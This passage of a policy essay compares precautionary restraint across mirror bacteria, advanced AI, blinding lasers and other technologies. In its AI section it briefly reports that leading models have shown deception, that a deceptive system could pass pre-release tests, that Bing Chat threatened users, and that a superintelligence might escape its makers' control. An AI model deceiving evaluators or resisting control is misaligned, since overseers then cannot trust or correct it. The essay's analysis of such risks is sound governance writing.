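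Sunstein objects that precautionary rules also forbid the alternatives, since those carry risks too, but this has little force here because not building mirror bacteria creates no comparable danger. WHO sees few likely benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity. The main practical benefit would be a cheap way to manufacture mirror molecules, and chemists may be able to make enough of them without any organism.

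The restriction would cover even weakened mirror bacteria, which departs sharply from the approach taken at Asilomar. Adamala and colleagues argue that biological safeguards can fail through evolution or human error, and that once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, somebody could remove its safeguards fairly easily. Medicine would be a poor backup. WHO expects only a few existing antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria. New drugs and vaccines might protect some people, but nobody could treat every threatened species.

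### The response in 2025 and 2026

The signatories set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion. More than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and conferences in Manchester and Singapore followed. The US National Academies held a workshop on the science and the milestones that might need governing, and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

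Some funders acted quickly. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American charity, declined to fund the creation of mirror organisms, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. The US government's July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research went further and barred federal, though not private, funding for such work. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, explains that the policy treats making a mirror organism as a way to increase the harm a biological agent can do.

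No treaty specifically forbids mirror life, and international bodies have so far given advice. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone can build a mirror organism. *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an international group that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has convened to recommend policies. The group's four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and Chenli Liu, who heads a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

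These documents provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. WHO's account relies heavily on the *Science* article. Two of Carnegie's four co-chairs signed the warning, and the signatories' fund provides the group's secretariat. Matthew Nicotra, another signatory, helped write RAND's guide. They may all be right, but a review by a separate team assigned to find flaws, as Ord and colleagues recommended for physics experiments, would be more convincing than another conference.

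### Where to draw the line

| Work | Proposal in the *Science* article | State of the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror molecules for medicine and research | No new restrictions | The UN's advisers consider the risks low |
| Ordinary cells built from non-living parts | Most work should continue | A 2026 review found generally no new categories of risk |
| A mirror ribosome | No specific recommendation | Some scientists consider it a red line |
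| A complete mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Prevent anyone from producing it | Scientists are still discussing which precursors to avoid |
| A mirror organism, even a weakened one | Prohibit | Wide agreement against it |

Much of the dispute concerns the middle of this table. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could make useful mirror proteins, but a mirror cell would also need one. The ribosome could not reproduce by itself, so a ban would forbid something harmless because of what somebody might do with it later. But if governments wait until a complete genome or set of proteins is within reach, far fewer obstacles will remain, and the laboratories involved will have more to lose by stopping.

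Researchers also disagree about whether rules should develop along with the science. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel favour this in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (2025) over a debate about whether to allow the research at all. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues reply in a RAND report, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), that adaptive rules offer little protection because there are few reliable warning signs, and it might already be too late to contain the first successful experiment. Their argument is convincing for mirror bacteria, but rules that change with the evidence make more sense for mirror molecules, which can do no irreversible harm by themselves. Adamala and colleagues also want regular reviews of the limits on precursors.

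### Objections

Not all scientists agree with the warning, RIA Novosti notes, and the argument's inferences are open to considerable doubt. A mirror bacterium might starve in competition with ordinary ones, or immune systems might cope better than tests on single proteins suggest. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), the review of synthetic cells in the table, does not settle the matter because it treats mirror biochemistry as a grey area bordering its subject. But critics who want to lift the restriction would have to show that the danger is very small, because the benefits are too modest to justify much risk.

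Broad rules could also restrict useful research. RIA Novosti headlined its article with the claim that a total ban would only do harm. A law against "mirror biology" would stop research on long-lasting drugs, and even a well-drafted law could discourage funders who do not want to check whether it allows a project. Monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components, which Adamala and colleagues suggest considering, would also burden honest laboratories, though far less than a ban.

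It is harder to judge whether to publicize the risk. Kalra and colleagues think somebody might pursue mirror life because they believe it would be a controllable weapon, and a public warning could give them the idea. Szilard chose secrecy in 1939 for a similar reason. But the ingredients and skills for mirror biology are spread around the world, so Kalra and colleagues consider secrecy both unworkable and likely to cause suspicion. Creating mirror life is also still far beyond a terrorist group's means, which makes this a relatively safe time to discuss it. The UN's advisers expect further progress to lower the cost and allow a wider range of people to try.

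A voluntary norm binds only those who accept it, and a single laboratory that rejects it could cause the disaster. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work with China first and to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. Such a promise would be risky in most arms races, but here the United States would give up almost nothing, because having its own mirror bacterium would not protect it from anyone else's.

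### Why agreement came quickly

Scientists had little to give up. The National Science Foundation's two grants for related work in 2019 totalled less than $4 million, and no company sold anything that depended on mirror organisms. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be building a mirror organism, although Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have stated the goal of making a mirror cell. Scientists also had no rival programme to fear, whereas Truman did when he decided to develop the hydrogen bomb.

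A mirror bacterium that spread as the warning describes would also infect its makers, their crops and their livestock, whereas a government can hope to aim a nuclear weapon at its enemies. People who accept the warning therefore have almost no reason to build a mirror bacterium. The remaining danger comes mainly from people who reject the warning or trust their own safeguards, so better evidence about the risk could do as much as a treaty to prevent it.

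These conditions hold less well for the mirror ribosome. A company could profit from mirror proteins long before anyone was close to building a mirror cell, and a country that gave up developing the ribosome might lose a drug industry to one that did not.

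## Advanced artificial intelligence

Advanced AI is already in wide use, so it is too late to govern it entirely before deployment, as scientists hope to do with mirror bacteria. But companies keep releasing new models, each of which may be able to do things that earlier ones could not, and governments can still decide what should happen before the next release. Some people fear that criminals or terrorists will use these models to break into computer networks or make pathogens. Others fear superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task and that its makers might be unable to control.

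Nobody has yet seen a catastrophe of either kind, so much of the dispute is about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill on the grounds that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had also objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

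### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against acting on forecasts. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because firms had to build products and reorganise their work. An attacker does not have to wait for firms to do this, so the paper's argument about safety depends instead on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

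Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurements showed which. By contrast, an estimate that nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of happening within a decade reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation will not remove that unpredictability.

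They also argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can calculate the odds, but AI forecasters can do neither, and their guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis is useless here, and that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

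The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* proposes resilience as an alternative to restricting access to AI. Resilience means preparing society to limit damage, whatever its source. When worms spread across the early internet, companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their software and sending out fixes faster, and nobody stopped the worms by restricting access to computers. To prevent biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

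They argue that restricting AI would be harder than restricting nuclear weapons because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best. A government policy of keeping AI in a few hands could fail if a single discovery made training much cheaper.

Resilience works well when society can survive the first shock and learn from it. This was true of computer worms but might not be true of an engineered pathogen. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the American government has done little to build resilience, because doing so requires many agencies to cooperate. As long as hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, delaying the spread of a dangerous ability by even a few months could be valuable.

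Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that misunderstood its orders would fail early. A deceptive system could pass those early tests, however, and leading models have already shown some deception. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better detection can solve. They may be right, but their view is also a forecast, and without past cases it is as hard to show that the risk is low as that it is high. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it.

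### Why the evidence may be biased

Casper and colleagues value evidence, but they argue that a government that waits for proof will systematically neglect certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, and the company never published a report explaining why. Researchers also prefer to study harms they can easily measure in a laboratory, and many work for, or have taken money from, the companies that regulation would affect.

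A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Nine successes exclude only failure rates above about 28 per cent, according to the formula behind the rule of three.

Their main proposal depends on the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation, like a ban on a food ingredient, limits what developers may do. Process regulation, like a requirement to print nutrition facts, governs how they do it. Knowing too little about a technology can justify postponing a ban, but it makes rules that produce information more urgent.

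Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States had fully adopted one. In terms of option value, these rules raise the chance of discovering a real danger while causing little delay.

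Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those that tobacco companies once used to delay regulation. The comparison shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong. Fears about recombinant DNA, for example, faded once biologists had studied their bacteria properly. People who work on preventing an AI catastrophe have biases too, since they are likely to notice signs of one. Developers worry that whatever they disclose will be used to justify bans or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators or courts, which is the purpose of collecting it.

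The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also want transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The camps disagree mainly about whether a government may stop a release because of harm that nobody has yet observed. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks a government may do this. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is not normal, partly because new models can have abilities that surprise even their developers.

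### Harm that builds up

Some researchers worry less about a single disaster than about gradual damage. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller threats gradually weaken economies and governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) likewise attributes the danger to interactions between AI, institutions and infrastructure, rather than to a separate device like a warhead.

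Harm from many uses of AI combined would resemble nuclear winter more than a nuclear strike. Counting warheads did not reveal the risk of nuclear winter, and testing an AI model by itself before release may likewise reveal little about what will happen when millions of people and companies use it at once. If so, governments would need to keep monitoring models after release, however good the earlier tests were.

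The comparison is weaker in one respect, because physicists could calculate how much sunlight a given amount of smoke would block, but nobody has an equivalent formula for the loss of trust in a government. Trend-following regulation also works best on slow, cumulative harm, as long as somebody measures the harm and there is no hidden threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such harms threaten human survival, but think that if AI is a normal technology, they matter far more than the catastrophic risks.

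### A jump in hacking ability

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. Anthropic described the model as a leap in finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks, called exploits. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it was a step up in a field already improving rapidly.

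*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of them measuring the ability to write exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview could often write exploits that let an attacker run any program on the target machine, which earlier models could rarely do.

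The evidence about finding flaws was much less clear. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have searched harder. In curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

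A jump of seven months of progress is small compared with the century-sized jumps Grace looked for in other technologies. It may still matter if it carries AI over a threshold, as *5 Takes on Mythos* suggests, or gives many more people a dangerous ability. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Open-weight models trail the best models by only months, so defenders have little time to prepare.

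### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI that helps to build better AI could cause a larger break. Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models had improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

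*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Many of the tasks had clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence on AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models could be explained by one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The general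 acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, tried to work out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats a model's capability as the product of computing power and software efficiency. If both had contributed equally to earlier growth, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. She allows for a range of two to three times.

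Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In her simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(*L* × *K*), where *L* is research labour and *K* is this computing power. If *K* is unchanged, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones are used up, so she guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally put the figure at twelve.

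Taking the square root is correct only if labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for only a third, researchers would need to be 8 to 27 times as productive, and if it counted for two-thirds, only about 3 to 5 times. Cotra warns that the gains could speed up further gains, and that a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but it had only about a year of faster progress at one company to study.

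By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

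Both statements could be true. If discoveries keep getting harder, a laboratory needs more and more research labour to maintain its pace, so AI could do much of the work without any visible acceleration. The situation may also have changed between the two statements. Google has not published enough data to tell.

### Acting on observed or expected danger

A rule that takes effect at a certain level of danger needs a trigger, which can be either a measurement or a forecast.

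| | Observed danger | Expected danger |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Measurements of harm or ability | A forecast of what is coming |
| Main advantage | Others can check the data | Action can begin before the danger arrives |
| Main weakness | It may come too late | The forecast may be wrong, or secret |
| Example from the ozone layer | The full phase-out of CFCs | The American ban on CFCs in most spray cans |

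Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, sets a threshold for when AI has greatly accelerated progress. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, provided that automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

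On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had shown. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

The company's history is a good argument for using forecasts. In October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. The delay matters more as progress speeds up. If a company is moving at twice its old pace and needs six months of results to confirm the change, by then it will have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

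Measurements can also be too imprecise to show whether a threshold has been crossed. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of that report that the factor was 1.97, which is below the threshold of two by far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Earlier in the year METR (2026) had found that a previous Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey.

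Forecasts are even harder for outsiders to assess. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and forecasts were among the material it kept METR from publishing. The company therefore decided for itself whether it had met its threshold, using evidence that the public cannot see. METR could keep a sealed copy of the forecasts and later publish a comparison with the results, to show whether the forecasts were trustworthy.

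How strong the evidence for a trigger must be depends on what the trigger sets off. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and models, and submit its risk reports to outside review. A false alarm would waste some money, so a forecast seems good enough. Halting development would cost far more and require better evidence. Anthropic has not promised such a halt, and says it cannot commit "unilaterally" to the more demanding measures it recommends for the whole industry.

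### What governments do before release

The American government has more power over new models than its published rules suggest. A June 2026 presidential order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but said it did not require licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

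Early access is a mild precaution. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing when the order was still a rumour, thought early access could give defenders time to prepare. They were more critical of measures that act on anticipated harm, burden people who have not caused it and bypass normal lawmaking. The forced withdrawal in June seems to fit that description.

Under an open licensing law, companies would at least know what evidence they need and how to appeal. With informal requests, officials can respond quickly to a surprising new ability, but nobody outside can judge whether they are being too strict or too lenient. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration would not release details of how its AI testing framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

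Companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House in an accord of 29 September. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. The accord is close to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommend, but it is not binding.

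The European Union has a binding law but has delayed part of it. Its AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, to meet certain duties before selling them. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans apps that create fake nude images of people. Legislators moved quickly against a harm that people had already suffered while giving companies more time to comply with rules meant to prevent future harms.

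### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

Some people want governments to stop the most dangerous kind of AI before anyone builds it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes MIRI's 2025 call for an international response to halt or strictly regulate development, including an "off switch". MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue goals that conflict with human survival, in which case developers could not learn from their first failure. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, in effect a moratorium, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

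A ban would need a clear limit, but developers are likely to approach superintelligence through a series of improvements, none of which is obviously the last safe one. Governments could instead limit the computing power used to train a model. Casper and colleagues admit that computing power is a poor measure of danger but argue that limits on it may be the only workable ones until agencies can test models well. More efficient training methods keep reducing the computing power needed, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

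Enforcing a ban would require even more cooperation than the Baruch Plan, which failed even though inspectors could have looked for uranium mines. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that a well-funded government can afford to build them. Supporters of a ban can reply that computing power, like uranium, is a physical resource. Casper and colleagues want developers to report how much computing power they use and where it is located, which would make a later limit easier to enforce.

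Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that a few powerful bodies would end up controlling AI. They would rather make capable models widely available so that defenders can use them. But they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so a policy that suits a future without superintelligence could be disastrous if one is built.

Other opponents think a ban would give up too much. The investor Marc Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem and regards regulation as an obstacle to progress. His objection is weaker against a ban limited to superintelligence, because existing AI would remain available, but society would still lose a great deal if superintelligence turned out to be safe. Oldenburg and Papyshev complain that both MIRI and Andreessen treat the future of AI as predetermined, which leaves little room for democratic choices. That seems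 unfair to MIRI, which would have no reason to call for a halt if it thought people could not choose one.

There may be more agreement about preparing for a halt than about starting one. MIRI wants an off switch, Casper and colleagues would require developers to document how they would shut down their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be ready to change course. If METR's estimate is right and the faster pace continues, governments have about half as long to prepare as the earlier trend suggested.

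## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Eight cases are too few to show how often restraint works, but one clear exception among them can refute a claim that something always holds. The entries on evidence and cost in this table are rough judgements.

| Case | When people noticed the danger | Evidence at the time | What they did | Could people undo the harm? | Who had to agree | Cost of restraint | Outcome |
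|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Three years before the first test | A cautious calculation, few measurements | Checked, then tested the bomb | No | One government | A possible delay to the bomb | The air did not burn |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Before anyone had built one | Speculative until 1939, overwhelming by 1945 | Tried secrecy, international ownership and a pledge | Arsenals can shrink, but a war is final | Mainly two rival powers | A military advantage | Mostly failed |
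| Nuclear winter | Decades after deployment | Models with very uncertain smoke figures | Changed policy little | No | Two powers, now nine | Most of their warheads | Still possible |
| Recombinant DNA | Within two years of the first experiments | A plausible mechanism, no observed harm | Paused, then matched containment to risk | Perhaps not | A few laboratories | Months of delay, then costly precautions | No known harm |
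| Ozone-destroying chemicals | After forty years of sales | Theory, later measured losses | Restricted sprays, then phased out production | Yes, over decades | A few companies, most governments | Moderate, thanks to substitutes | The ozone layer is recovering |
| Solar geoengineering | Before deployment | Good on cooling, weak on regional effects | Stopped some experiments | Only slowly, if a programme is large | Few states could deploy it | Possibly large | Nobody has deployed it |
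| Mirror bacteria | At least ten years ahead | Experiments on molecules, inference about organisms | Some funders refused money | Probably not | Few laboratories and funders | Small | Nobody is known to be building one |
| Advanced AI | Before and during deployment | Measured for hacking, disputed for loss of control | Tests, commitments, informal licensing | Depends on the harm | Many companies and states | Very large | Undecided |

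### How much evidence early action needs

Early action does not always need strong evidence. Biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments, and the United States banned most CFC sprays, before anyone had observed the harm they feared. The plan for international control of atomic energy failed even though nobody doubted, after Hiroshima, what an atomic bomb could do to a city.

The cost of restraint explains these outcomes better. If a restriction costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L*, it is worth adopting on average when the probability of the loss is above *C*/*L*. For a loss of 10,000 units, a restriction that costs 10 is worth adopting if the probability is above 0.1 per cent, and one that costs 1,000 if it is above 10 per cent. Governments rarely make this calculation, but their treatment of CFCs was roughly consistent with it. They restricted CFCs in spray cans, which had cheap substitutes,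 on the basis of theory alone, but phased CFCs out fully only after scientists had measured ozone losses.

The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. The United States and the Soviet Union hardly considered the risk of famine in India or Brazil when they decided how many warheads to keep.

### Rivalry and the ban on blinding lasers

Rivalry prevented restraint over the hydrogen bomb but not over lasers designed to blind soldiers. On 13 October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned the use and transfer of these lasers, although China was already marketing one and the United States was about to manufacture another.

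Sweden had first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Arkin (1995) in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter again in 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on how the weapons worked and how blindness compared with other war injuries. Opponents of a ban argued that being blinded was better than being killed.

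Two laser weapons ended the indifference. In spring 1995 a Chinese company offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, and the American army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Stronger evidence did help in this case, but it was evidence that blinding weapons were nearly ready. The Red Cross had already documented how cruel they would be.

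The United States opposed the ban until September 1995, when it changed its policy after pressure from campaigners and 51 members of Congress. It then cancelled the rifle laser, a planned $250 million programme. A Pentagon official explained that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people.

Rivalry even helped the ban on blinding lasers. The lasers would be cheap and portable, so any army that used them would soon face enemies who had them too. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, this reasoning helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

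By 2015, no member had broken the treaty banning blinding lasers and no state had used them in war, according to *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015). But the ban does not cover production, because some governments said that would require inspections, and it permits lasers aimed at optical equipment. The ban may also have come after the first use. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that the Red Cross counted an American soldier, blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991, among the first known victims.

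Crootof lists twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective, if armies can achieve much the same result in another way, and if others can detect violations. Armies could temporarily dazzle enemy soldiers instead of blinding them, whereas Truman's advisers thought nothing could replace the hydrogen bomb. Rivalry therefore seems to prevent restraint mainly when a weapon promises a large advantage that rivals cannot quickly match or obtain by other means.

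The timing of restrictions also matters. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) contrasts blinding lasers with landmines, which armies already relied on when governments began to restrict them. A 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines, but in 2025 several European countries announced or pursued plans to leave it.

### Benefits that people have passed up

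The laser ban meant giving up little, which fits the belief that voluntary halts last only when a technology's benefits are small or distant. The research group AI Impacts has looked for exceptions. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for the three cases the group had investigated by October 2023.

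| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | Ethics boards are blamed for harm but get little credit for benefits |

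These sums are enormous, but it is unclear who could have collected them. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A company that finished its Covid vaccine two months earlier might have saved many lives without earning much more. The restraint over nuclear power and vaccine trials was also not purely voluntary, because law reinforced it.

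The belief about voluntary halts therefore needs amending, because people may give up a very large benefit to society if nobody able to break the halt would receive much of that benefit. On this view, restraint on solar geoengineering will become less secure if companies like Stardust can sell the technology to governments. AI is a harder case still, because Korzekwa expects its developers to capture its value more easily than the builders of nuclear power stations could.

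Past restraint was also incomplete, which matters more for some dangers than for others. Two nuclear power stations produce roughly twice as much waste as one, so building fewer helps even if some countries keep building. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, stopping most developers would not be enough to prevent one.

People have rarely restricted a technology that would make them much richer. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) treats the Industrial Revolution as the closest comparison and finds that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its industrial inventions abroad. The paper concludes that regulation could delay the economic effects of AI, but finds no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades.

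### Whether everything possible gets built

Many people go further and believe that someone will eventually build whatever can be built. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a careful version, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research and development effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. The conjecture would be false if one of these capabilities stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people could develop it but never did. It does not predict that people will use every capability they obtain.

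In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg supports the conjecture by arguing that a harmful technology is more likely to be built when more groups are able to build it. If each group has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the technology worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 23 per cent for five groups and 92 per cent for fifty. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It is less severe if the groups share what they know, as the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria did.

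The conjecture has many apparent exceptions. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) reports that states pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Caution does not explain every case. People in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

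None of this can refute the conjecture, because its supporters can always reply that somebody will build the technology later. For the same reason, the conjecture is of little use to a government planning for the next thirty years. A delay of that length could be long enough to find a defence or to discover that the danger was imaginary.

Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide. American export controls on encryption, for example, largely failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. But visible facilities alone are not enough. The hydrogen bomb needed huge facilities and only two governments were close to building it, but both wanted it badly.

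### Alarms that came to nothing

Delaying a technology is a waste if the danger was never real. The best-known example may be "grey goo", the fear that self-copying microscopic machines would spread across the world and destroy all life. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, who worried about both nanotechnology and AI, called for people to give up developing the most dangerous technologies.

Many experts at a 2003 workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). In 2004, a member of the British panel studying nanotechnology called grey goo "science fiction" (Grist, *U.K. Nanotech Study Panel Urges Caution*). Eric Drexler, a pioneer of the field, thought runaway replicators were possible in theory but unnecessary, because machines that do not copy themselves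 could manufacture things more simply and efficiently. He complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that the fear had diverted attention from more serious issues.

Grey goo is a clearer false alarm than recombinant DNA. With recombinant DNA, biologists took precautions and then saw no harm, so nobody can be sure whether the precautions were necessary. Self-replicating nanomachines faced no comparable restrictions, and still nobody built one. The case is not quite settled, though, because AI Impacts lists nanotechnology among the technologies that people may have chosen not to pursue despite their appeal, and it has not yet investigated whether that happened.

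An averted disaster can look like a false alarm. Suppose scientists give ten warnings, four of them correct, and governments respond successfully to all ten. No disaster follows, so a critic could call all ten warnings false alarms. Telling the two apart requires studying the danger itself. Physicists did this when they measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Chemists could estimate what CFCs would have done because part of the damage had already occurred.

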